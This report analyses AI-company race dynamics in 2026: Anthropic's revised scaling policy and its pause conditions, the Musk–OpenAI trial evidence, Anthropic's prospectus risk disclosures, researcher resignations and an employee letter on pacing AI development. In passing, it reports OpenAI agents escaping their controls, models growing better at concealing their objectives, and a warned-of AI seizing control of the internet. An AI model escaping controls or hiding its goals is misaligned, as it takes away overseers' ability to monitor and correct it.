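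| Scenario | Trigger | Evidence required | Anthropic's duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and no competitor will have one soon | "Clear evidence" about competitors | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | "Strong evidence" about all of them | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it can |
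| A competitor has a better measure | The measure is a significant improvement on Anthropic's own, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | "Strong evidence" that the competitor has implemented it | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic judges the evidence in each case. It warned that it would often lack the information to know whether a scenario applied, and would then have to use its best judgement.

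Anthropic's duty to delay while in the lead can end quickly, because waiting gives competitors time to catch up. If Anthropic were four months ahead and its rivals kept working at full speed, the policy would require a delay of about four months at most. The delay is also easier to end than to start, since Anthropic has to wait only if there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, but it can stop once it no longer believes its lead is significant.

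The duty to match careful rivals applies only if every rival is careful, so small doubts about each one add up. If Anthropic wanted to be 90 percent sure that four independent competitors were all careful, each would have to be about 97 percent likely to be careful.

Neither duty to delay applies if several companies are close together and at least one may be careless, because Anthropic then isn't clearly ahead and can't be confident that all its rivals are safe. The industry looked roughly like this in 2026, and the February rewrite was meant to prepare for that situation. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and added to the appendix that it "would strongly consider" pausing in cases the scenarios did not cover, but rivals can't count on that as they could on a duty.

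The scenario in which a competitor has a better safety measure is easier to trigger but requires less of Anthropic. For example, if OpenAI's new monitoring were clearly better than Anthropic's and Anthropic could copy it for the same cost, Anthropic would have to seriously try to do so, but it could keep releasing models in the meantime.

In terms of the two-developer example, Appendix A is a rule for an assurance game. A company that follows it will hold back if it is confident enough that the others are doing the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, the company would give up an advantage each time it matched a careful rival. The rule can also fail in an assurance game, because if every developer adopted it and waited for strong evidence about the others, they could all keep racing without breaking it. Anthropic hopes to avoid this by publishing evidence of its own safeguards first and encouraging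 other developers to do the same.

Rivals' conduct can also count in favour of going ahead. In the risk reports it publishes every three to six months, Anthropic may argue that its own models add little to a danger that other developers create anyway. In the earlier five-developer example, each developer could truthfully say that stopping alone would cut the risk only from 15 percent to 12. Anthropic accepted conditions on using this argument. If it finds that the industry is imposing a high risk and relies partly on this argument to continue, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major part in a decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate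 oversight body, must explicitly approve the report.

### Google DeepMind's broader condition

Google DeepMind included a competitor clause in its *Frontier Safety Framework* before Anthropic's rewrite. In the February 2025 version, it presented its precautions as recommendations for the whole industry, because some would do society little good unless all relevant developers took them. It added that its own adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

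Google DeepMind had given much the same reasons as Anthropic a year earlier, but left itself more freedom. OpenAI must confirm that the risk has changed, announce its adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's, and Anthropic has at least described when it would delay. Google DeepMind's sentence contains no trigger, standard of evidence or duty to announce anything. A rival could tell from it that Google DeepMind might not follow its own framework, but could not predict when that would happen.

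Anthropic received far more criticism than Google DeepMind, probably because it had promised more. This gives companies an awkward incentive to be vague, since a developer that writes a vague policy at the start may draw less criticism than one that makes a clear promise and later withdraws it openly.

### Anthropic meets its threshold

Both of the duties to delay in Appendix A depend on Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic declared in an amended prospectus for its share offering that it had met this threshold, so the duties were no longer purely hypothetical. Zinner (2026) compared the successive versions of the prospectus in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. An amendment from November 2 had warned that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold.

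A model meets the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic can also meet it without such a model, through what it calls "dramatic acceleration". For this, it must see, or expect to see, AI capabilities improve at twice both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen over an extended period without such help. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling, and likely that the trend will lead to even faster progress.

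Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Suppose a developer normally triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its methods each year, for a ninefold gain in effective scale. At twice that rate, it would make two ninefold gains in a year, for an 81-fold gain overall.

Anthropic had revised this definition in April and again in July. The July revision excluded cases where AI was greatly speeding up research but overall progress was constant or slowing for other reasons. Only four months later, Anthropic declared that it had met the narrower threshold, which suggests that the revision was not an attempt to avoid it, though the timing might look that way. It based the declaration on its overall pace and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before the declaration, it had published its assessment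 that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, although it was uncertain. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed it in July.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on July 8, was probably still in force. Anthropic promises to publish any new version by the day it takes effect, and Zinner found nothing on its policy page dated later than the August risk report.

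Anthropic said in the prospectus that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and that further reports would follow. That left open which of the three scenarios, if any, Anthropic thought applied.

Anthropic would have had difficulty showing that it was in the lead. The expected acceleration suggests that a highly capable model might be close, but Zinner noted that Anthropic had not said which future models it meant or when it expected them. Anthropic would also have needed clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that at the end of November Amodei described the leading American companies as often only a few months apart. Anthropic may have been further ahead earlier in the year. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as writing in October that, by holding back a model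 called Mythos from February to June, the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

Showing that all the relevant competitors had strong safety measures would have been even harder. OpenAI's agents had escaped its controls in both July and September, and the Future of Life Institute had given xAI a failing grade. The duty to copy a competitor's better measure could have applied, but it could also have applied before November 10, and it doesn't require a delay. On the most likely reading of Appendix A, crossing the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to slow down.

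Once the threshold is crossed, Anthropic also plans to complete ambitious security research, keep central records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, and test its safeguards more aggressively. It recommends a much more demanding standard for the industry at the same threshold: a developer should be able to argue strongly that even state-backed attackers and its own chief executive could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to lead the industry in reducing these risks, but wrote that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about AI this advanced.

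A year earlier, the same finding could have forced Anthropic to hold back until the required safeguards were ready. The policy then in force also had a threshold for dramatic acceleration, though it defined acceleration somewhat differently, and Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy a model that crossed a threshold without those safeguards. But the company might have used the footnote about careless rivals to lower its requirements.

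Anthropic did slow down in one respect, moving the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January to improve its security and alignment work. Appendix A is unlikely to be the reason. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October 26 prospectus, two weeks before it announced that it had met the threshold. The delay is better evidence that Anthropic will sometimes hold back when no rule requires it. Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, so rivals have to take Anthropic's word for how much it gave up.

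Anthropic will probably have to explain its position soon. On November 5, its co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report "in the coming weeks" on where the company stood against its policy (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The next regular risk report is due by February 2027. If that report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic removes important information from the public version, an outside reviewer must see the full text and publish an assessment. Anthropic could argue that this duty has not yet begun, because it declared the threshold met without identifying any current model that had crossed it.

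### Whether the promise to pause was binding

Anthropic's critics say that the February rewrite broke a promise. In October 2023, Evan Hubinger, who already worked at Anthropic, argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* that such policies made a pause practical by setting out in advance what would make a developer stop and what would let it resume. Someone who read that, along with Anthropic's own description of a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models, could reasonably conclude that the company had bound itself to stop.

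Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic "importantly broke promises, that people relied upon". In his view, this made it harder for companies and governments to trust and coordinate with Anthropic and each other. He gave Anthropic credit for admitting in advance that it would not keep the promises, but thought it still had to accept the consequences. He also reported that outsiders were asking why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic couldn't.

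Others had doubted the commitment well before 2026. After the Seoul summit, one writer argued in a discussion on the forum LessWrong, titled *Anthropic's responsible scaling policy and long term benefit*, that the policy did not strictly require a pause. The writer also did not expect Anthropic to pause in practice, and thought the company had presented the policy misleadingly. On this view, Anthropic had promised little of what it gave up in February.

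Anthropic could change the policy. It calls the policy voluntary and a "living document", its board can approve amendments, and no outsider had the power to enforce the earlier versions. The right to amend the policy doesn't settle whether Anthropic should have used it, since people usually make promises because they could otherwise do something else. But that right does affect how much weight a rival should have given the promise. If a company can withdraw a promise before having to keep it, rivals learn more from the promise about the company's present intentions than about its future conduct.

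Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, argues that specific commitments were the wrong strategy and that Anthropic does better with ambitious goals. Mowshowitz noted that Karnofsky was not at the company when it made the original commitments. Semafor reported that a board member defended the new flexibility as better than Anthropic tying itself to the mast, and that an executive had told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". The mast metaphor better suits the critics' argument. Odysseus had his crew tie him up because he expected the Sirens to change his mind, and a promise to pause was useful because Anthropic might similarly change its mind.

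The argument continued in October, when Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, included the abandoned commitments in a list of complaints about Anthropic. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei answered Calvin directly with a list of sacrifices, including delaying Mythos, supporting a California safety law, aggressively filtering biological content and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic had given up a great deal, though he thought other considerations had forced several of the decisions.

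Amodei's list is reasonable evidence that Anthropic cares about safety, but Calvin's complaint was about what Anthropic had bound itself to do. At the end of November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. A rival may believe him and still be unable to predict when Anthropic would stop, because the decision would depend on Anthropic's own judgement of the danger.

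## Court exhibits, investor filings and resignations

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their pledges and safety policies knowing that rivals, regulators and customers would read them. During 2026 the public also learned what some of the companies' leaders and employees had told each other, their investors and a court. Such statements can reveal more than a pledge because the speaker expected privacy or risked a penalty for lying, although people also tailor what they say to colleagues, shareholders and jurors.

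### OpenAI's early fear of Google

Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. In 2024 he sued the company, Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its investor Microsoft, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The trial began in a federal court in Oakland in April 2026 (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). The dispute revealed years of private emails, many of them about Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014.

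In May 2015, Altman told Musk in an email that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Later that year, Musk suggested calling their new laboratory "Freemind", as a contrast to what he saw as DeepMind's "one ring to rule them all" mindset, and Altman replied that the name conveyed the right spirit, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*.

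OpenAI sounded quite different in its public announcement that December. It said it wanted to benefit humanity as a whole, had no need to make money, and would collaborate freely with other institutions. It did not mention beating Google, but it argued that the world would need a leading laboratory willing to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests, which implied some doubt about the existing laboratories.

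The announcement also said OpenAI would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work. About three weeks later, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who led its research, wrote to the other founders that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to advanced AI. He worried that if OpenAI shared everything, someone unscrupulous with enormous computing power could use the results to build an unsafe system. Musk agreed. OpenAI published this exchange in March 2024 in response to an earlier lawsuit by Musk.

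Sutskever's email is a nearly pure example of a private expectation that differed from a public promise. OpenAI's founders expected the policy of openness to lapse because of what others would do. They had left themselves room for this by encouraging researchers to publish rather than promising publication. But an outsider who read only the announcement would have had little reason to expect their later secrecy.

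The fear of falling behind also shaped how OpenAI raised money. In 2016 Musk complained to Sutskever that their rivals were playing in the Super Bowl while OpenAI was in the Puppy Bowl, a televised game between puppies. By 2017 the founders were arguing over whether Musk should control a new for-profit company. Sutskever told Musk that the other founders shared his worry that Hassabis could use advanced AI to create a dictatorship, so it would be a mistake to let Musk become a dictator. In his journal, Brockman asked whether OpenAI wanted to be "the people who bring elon to control of the AGI", but noted that Musk was famous and smart and had the resources.

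These worries were more about who would hold power if Google succeeded than about whether Google would test its models carefully. They correspond to enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, where a race is more dangerous when competitors mind a rival's success. The emails also make OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a "value-aligned" project look narrower, because anyone who had read Sutskever's 2017 email would not have expected OpenAI to give DeepMind that label.

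Big Technology reports that emails among Microsoft executives showed a fear of losing out to Amazon's cloud business. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, was meanwhile "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI". A company can therefore help to finance competition in AI without expecting anyone to achieve AGI soon.

Lawyers decided which of these documents the jury saw. Musk owned a competing developer, and his side wanted to show that OpenAI's leaders had been dishonest, while OpenAI's side wanted to show that Musk had sought control. On the night before the trial, after settlement talks failed, Musk texted Brockman that he and Altman would soon be "the most hated men in America", and OpenAI's lawyers made this public too. Neither side had much reason to look for an email in which a founder praised DeepMind's safety work. The exhibits prove that the fear of Google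 existed, but not how often anyone disagreed with it.

Even the private emails were written for an audience. When Altman wrote in May 2015, he was courting a rich backer who already distrusted DeepMind, and appealing to that distrust was a good way to win him over. The emails also don't show that the founders were wrong about Google, because they contain only the founders' guesses. The Riyadh researchers could measure an error because they had both the men's guesses and their neighbours' real opinions.

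### Murati's testimony about GPT-4 Turbo

Mira Murati, a former chief technology officer of OpenAI, testified that Altman had told her a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need to go before the deployment safety board, which reviewed models before release. According to the website techyes's account of her video deposition, Altman attributed this decision to OpenAI's legal department. A lawyer asked Murati whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, and she answered "No." She had checked his statement with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as general counsel.

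OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, less than four months after it had promised the White House to test its models before release. The White House commitments covered models more powerful than GPT-4, so they probably applied to GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI advertised as more capable. But they did not mention an internal board or specify who should approve a release. OpenAI could therefore have tested GPT-4 Turbo thoroughly and skipped the board without breaking its commitments.

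If Murati's account is right, it favours the explanation that the promises were never firm. She says the head of the company misstated what its rules required, and nothing she is reported to have said suggests that a competitor's release was the reason. The episode resembles OpenAI's later decision that GPT-4.1 needed no safety report because it was not a frontier model. In both cases, someone inside the company decided that an existing safeguard did not apply.

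When Musk's lawyers cross-examined Altman in May, they used testimony from Murati, Sutskever and the former director Helen Toner to attack his credibility. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that OpenAI's broader answer was that Musk had sued mainly to undermine a top competitor to xAI. That is a good reason to distrust Musk's motives, but it doesn't address what Murati said about the safety board.

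Murati had her own reasons to criticize Altman. She briefly replaced him when the board removed him in November 2023, and she has since founded a competing AI company. But she spoke under oath and did not present herself as a whistleblower. She called her criticism "completely management related" and said she had wanted Altman to lead clearly and not undermine her.

News reports of Murati's testimony conflict. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, Murati said that Altman was "creating chaos" and was sometimes deceptive with her and others. Bloomberg Government attributed the chaos to Musk. The first version fits better with the rest of her testimony, which was largely about Altman. The exhibit that drew the most attention had little to do with safety. It was a text message in which Murati told Altman, during his brief removal,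 "Sam this is very bad," and Fortune (2026) described the many internet jokes about it.

Toner, another witness, said that the board often learned of important events at OpenAI from Twitter instead of from Altman. If so, OpenAI's rivals probably lacked a reliable picture of how it made decisions. Rosie Campbell, a former policy researcher, also testified that OpenAI had changed from a research organisation where people discussed the safety of advanced AI into one more focused on products.

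Musk claimed in court that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose. A win for either side on that claim would not have established whether Altman misled Murati or whether the founders were right to fear Google.

### What Anthropic told investors

Before a company sells shares to the American public, it must publish a prospectus describing its business and its risks. Investors can sue over false statements and important omissions, so misleading readers in a prospectus carries a legal risk that doing so in a voluntary pledge may not. Anthropic made its prospectus public on October 26, 2026.

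The risk section of Anthropic's prospectus took up 93 of 335 pages, or about 28 percent. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* compares this with the prospectus of SpaceX, the owner of xAI, where risks filled 38 of more than 250 pages, or at most about 15 percent. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company shared this concern. Anthropic also wrote that its models had become better at concealing their objectives, and that it might therefore become less able to measure how well they were aligned.

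Two of the warnings concern other developers. Anthropic told investors that the rest of the industry might not adopt similar safety measures, leaving dangers that its own precautions could not remove (summarised in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*). Anthropic also warned that a serious accident involving any frontier AI could provoke a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt the company, even if its own models had not caused the accident.

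The second warning describes an incentive that most of the race models leave out. If one careless company can damage the whole industry's business, every developer has a commercial reason to want the others held to strict rules. It has much less reason to go beyond those rules on its own, since its caution won't protect it from a competitor's accident.

All this is broadly what Anthropic says in public. In February, when it withdrew its promise to pause, it argued that the least careful developers would set the pace if a careful one stopped. The prospectus, which states that advanced systems "could" pose catastrophic risks, is milder than what the company's executives have said. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. Boston 25 News reports that he warned in September that, in six months to a year, an AI might direct enough agents to seize control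 of the whole internet.

Reviewers disagreed about how the S-1 presented risk. Nolan called it perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures from any company preparing to go public. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. Both can be right, because Nolan compared Anthropic with ordinary companies, while Mowshowitz compared the filing with Anthropic's other statements.

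Fear of lawsuits encourages a company to list every danger it can think of in its prospectus, since investors are far more likely to sue over a missing warning than an unnecessary one. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. The market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, may have prompted some passages. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* explains that the commission's staff may ask a company to expand its discussion of risks while they review a confidential draft, and Anthropic submitted its first draft on June 1. But the company also wants to sell shares, which gives it a reason to describe each danger calmly.

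A warning in a prospectus is weak evidence of what a company believes if almost any company would include it. Suppose 99 percent of developers that seriously expect their rivals to be careless would list that danger, and 90 percent of developers without that expectation would list it too. An investor who thought there was a 50 percent chance that a developer held this expectation should raise that estimate to only about 52 percent after reading the warning.

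The parts of the prospectus that describe plans and contracts are harder to dismiss. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors that its core business plan is to "close the loop", meaning to have AI take over the work of improving AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Yet Anthropic's safety policy treats automated AI research as a threshold for its most demanding precautions. Anthropic said on November 2 that it might soon meet that threshold, and declared it met in a further amendment on November 10. Mowshowitz also concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would place outside evaluators inside the company but would not otherwise slow down unless the whole industry did.

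Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, according to its amended prospectus of November 2 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Spread evenly over two decades, that would be about $45 billion a year. In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $68 billion a year, and it made an operating loss of $567 million.

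Many of these payments fall due whether or not Anthropic uses the computers, and the company warned that slower growth could strain its finances. The payments give a rough measure of competitive pressure. In the two-developer example, the payoff from holding alone was 0, and contracts like these lower it, since a developer that held back would lose customers and still have to pay. The contracts also suggest that Anthropic didn't expect a long slowdown when it signed them. This isn't certain, because Anthropic could use the computers to serve existing models or do safety research, and it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June.

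Some of the money goes to competitors. Anthropic has agreed to spend about $121 billion on Google's cloud services and, according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*, up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX. Google also holds shares in Anthropic. A supplier or shareholder gains when a rival succeeds, which should reduce enmity as the race model defines it. But a supplier also loses business if that rival slows down, so the contracts give Google and SpaceX a reason to dislike a pause by Anthropic.

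Ordinary shareholders could not force Anthropic to race. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance their financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single special share gives the seven founders 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of the directors. The founders could therefore accept a costly delay even if other shareholders objected. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would hold after the company missed a revenue target. The legal structure makes a pause possible, but the people who would decide on one have told investors that they must keep up with their rivals.

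### Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon resigned publicly on September 7, 2026, after three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of behaving irresponsibly. He wrote that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while staff at Anthropic understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". As *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) summarizes his account, Anthropic staff reasoned that no rival would act as responsibly as they would, so Anthropic had the best chance of building extremely powerful AI safely.

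This is the second-order belief that the prospectus only hints at, stated by someone who had heard it from colleagues. It is also the reasoning of the "Saviour's Trap", in which each developer thinks the world will be safer if it wins. The belief has some outside support, since the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic the highest safety grade of any developer. But the most careful company can always truthfully say that no rival is as responsible, however small its lead. To justify racing, Anthropic's staff would need to believe that their rivals are much less careful and that racing doesn't cancel out the difference.

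Coxon doubted that they had judged this well. In an interview reported in Axios's *Scoop*, he said it sometimes felt as if there was "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help to justify pushing ahead. He had worked at both American companies, so he could compare what people at Anthropic said about OpenAI with what he had seen at OpenAI. Few people could make that comparison, and his remark is among the most direct evidence that one developer misjudges another.

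Correcting the error would not necessarily end the race. Coxon also thought that OpenAI's staff took the danger too lightly, so he may have considered Anthropic's distrust exaggerated but not baseless. In version A of the two-developer example, a developer holds back only if it gives its rival at least a 2/3 chance of doing the same. If people at Anthropic put OpenAI's chance at 20 percent and the true figure is 40, they are badly mistaken but would still race if they knew the truth. OpenAI also gave them new cause for suspicion that summer when, ten days after describing its partial halt, it began training a model it called significantly more powerful than Astra.

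Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he was concerned about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". Saying he had not seen this happen weakens his accusation but makes him more believable, because someone who wanted only to damage Anthropic probably wouldn't have volunteered it. It also separates racing from cutting corners, since a company can let its rivals set its pace and still carry out every safety check it has promised, at least for a while.

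To speak, he gave up his first shares in Anthropic, leaving after four months at the company, two months before he would have received them. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which might gain value if Anthropic did badly, but he had criticised OpenAI at least as sharply.

### Replies from people who stayed

Two senior Anthropic researchers responded to Coxon publicly and kept their jobs. Hubinger wrote that "Jacob is correct here" about the belief that AI could kill everyone, and put the risk above 10 percent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. His reply supports Coxon on the danger but is not evidence of whether Anthropic's staff judge OpenAI fairly.

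Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, and that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. If he is right about seniority, the people with the most power to change course are also the most worried, and Anthropic's leaders are unlikely to privately think the danger is slight. Nolan reported that executives at both OpenAI and Anthropic had argued that safety and capability were not inherently in conflict, because more powerful models seemed better at following users' intentions most of the time. A rival who listened only to the executives would hear less alarm than Marks described.

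The replies matter because people who resign are an unrepresentative sample of researchers. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and 100 of them think it reckless. If each of the 100 has a 5 percent chance of leaving and speaking out in a given year, and each of the other 900 has a 0.1 percent chance, about six would be expected to do so that year. Around 85 percent of those six would call the company reckless, although only 10 percent of its researchers think so.

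Hubinger and Marks, who had not left, agreed with Coxon about the danger, and a much larger group of outsiders roughly agreed too. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent gave a 10 percent chance that losing control of advanced AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. But Coxon's view that Anthropic was too suspicious of its rivals may have been limited to people who quit, since neither reply confirmed it and he had been at the company for only four months.

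Employees who stay are also a biased sample. Their pay depends on the company's success, and those who choose to remain at Anthropic have a reason to believe that other developers are worse. If believing that rivals are careless keeps people in their jobs, a company will gradually fill with people who believe it, whether or not it is true.

### Robinson's departure from OpenAI

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

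Robinson could cite the recent New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security, and OpenAI could cite its recent decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI could have had a broken culture and still cancelled the release, since a company can override its staff in the spring and become more careful after an embarrassing accident in the summer.

Robinson was an informed witness because he wrote OpenAI's safety reports, so he knew more than most about what the company tested and what it chose to publish. His reported complaint was about OpenAI's own conduct, whereas Coxon had also described what Anthropic's staff thought of other companies. Robinson's account therefore gives competitors evidence about how OpenAI will behave, and a reason to trust it less. Anyone at Anthropic who already expected the worst of OpenAI would have found it easy to believe him and to overlook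 the model that OpenAI had decided not to release.

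## The 2026 employee letter on slowing AI development

Coxon and Robinson had both signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that employees of AI companies published on July 28, 2026. If many people at these companies privately wanted a slower pace but thought few of their colleagues did, the public list of names could show them that others agreed. The list can also be compared with at least one earlier estimate. The previous autumn, a researcher at Google DeepMind had guessed how many employees would publicly make a stronger demand.

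### The request and the people behind it

The signatories warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it. In the text on the letter's website, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they asked only that the US government back international work on technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

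The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and said they didn't want a pause but wanted to be able to have one later, with a third party's support (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

Axios reported that Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter the day it came out. Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately respond to CNN.

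The launch-day list had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. By July 30 there were 1,273 "verified signatories", according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026). An OpenAI employee known online as Roon said he had signed with his own name and the organisers had chosen to display his pseudonym, so they evidently collected real names in at least one case. Readers could look up most of the named signatories but had to trust the organisers about the anonymous ones.

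Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reported 1,324 signatories on August 2. By then they included Sutskever, who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence.

A copy of the launch-day list saved by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier* shows that nearly all the signatures came from four companies. No one on the list gave xAI or a Chinese developer as their employer. Amodei had signed, but Altman and Hassabis had not. Zuckerberg was openly hostile. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, Zuckerberg complained that rival companies' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

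That evening, the AI researcher Andrew Trask estimated what share of each company's staff had signed. Mowshowitz reprinted Trask's figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

| Company | Signatures on the saved list | Signatures in Trask's count | Staff on LinkedIn | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
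| Google and Google DeepMind | 191 | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | not counted | not counted | none |

These percentages are rough. LinkedIn misses employees who have no profile and includes people who have left without updating theirs. Trask also counted signatures by searching the letter's website for each company's name, which could count someone twice if they had also left a comment.

The Google figure is the least reliable because some signatories worked outside Google DeepMind, including a security officer at Google Cloud. Google as a whole employs far more than 10,219 people, so the share of all its staff who signed must be well below 1.9 percent. The share at Google DeepMind alone could be higher or lower than 1.9 percent.

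### Reasons for silence in 2025

In the autumn of 2025, critics of the AI companies publicly called on the companies' safety researchers to speak out against the race and for a ban on artificial general intelligence. Several researchers replied online. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants the race to stop. Soares wanted people at the companies to say they would rather every company shut down, including their own. Nanda wrote that he would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 employees, out of thousands, would say so.

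Nanda's main reason was that many safety researchers did not agree with the demand. He thought a ban was politically unrealistic and that governments would probably implement it badly. Others in the discussion thought a pause would be more useful later, when there would be better evidence of misalignment and AI could help with safety research. One opposed a pause partly because it would deprive people of AI's benefits. These people were not hiding support for a ban, so learning their colleagues' opinions would not have led them to express any.

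Nanda also thought that if researchers spoke out, senior managers might come to see safety researchers as "radical troublemakers" and stop listening to them. He did not expect a company to fire anyone for their opinions, but he thought it might stop an outspoken researcher from giving interviews. If he was right, a researcher could know exactly what colleagues thought and still have a good reason to keep quiet in public. He suggested arguing the case inside the company instead, which he thought was less risky.

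A former employee of both OpenAI and DeepMind gave an explanation closer to pluralistic ignorance. He recalled "a vague miasma of fear" about talking publicly, though in hindsight there was often nothing specific to fear. He had come to think that very few people act on their own view of what would embarrass a company, and that almost everyone is watching everyone else. Miller's witnesses to an emergency were similarly misled by each other's calm.

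An Anthropic employee described a different belief about what staff at rival companies thought. This person was about 70 percent confident that a worldwide moratorium lasting decades would be better than the current course, and regularly said so at work without feeling that it hurt them. They kept working to make Anthropic's models more capable because they thought Anthropic's influence was valuable, but they would probably have quit if they had believed that a large share of staff at other companies agreed with them. They compared their situation to playing against "defect-bot", a program that never cooperates.

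This person kept working on a technology they thought the world was developing recklessly because of a belief about rivals' employees. If that belief was false, correcting it might have changed what this person did. But the discussion took place on a forum popular with people who worry about AI, so we can't tell from it how common such reasoning was across the companies.

### Hidden agreement or new agreement

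Nanda's guess of 50 may still have been right in July 2026, even though the letter drew 1,134 signatures. He was guessing how many of his colleagues would ask for everyone to stop, and few of the 70 public comments on the launch-day list asked for that.

Nanda had pointed out that mild wording makes a difference. In the 2025 discussion, Leo Gao wrote that racing to superintelligence before knowing how to make it safe seemed really bad, and that he wished the world could coordinate not to do it. Nanda thought this was obviously reasonable, and that even a strong opponent of a ban could agree with it. The July letter was similarly mild, and Nanda signed it. He wrote that coordinating a change of pace might be necessary and would take preparation, so having the option was "obviously good".

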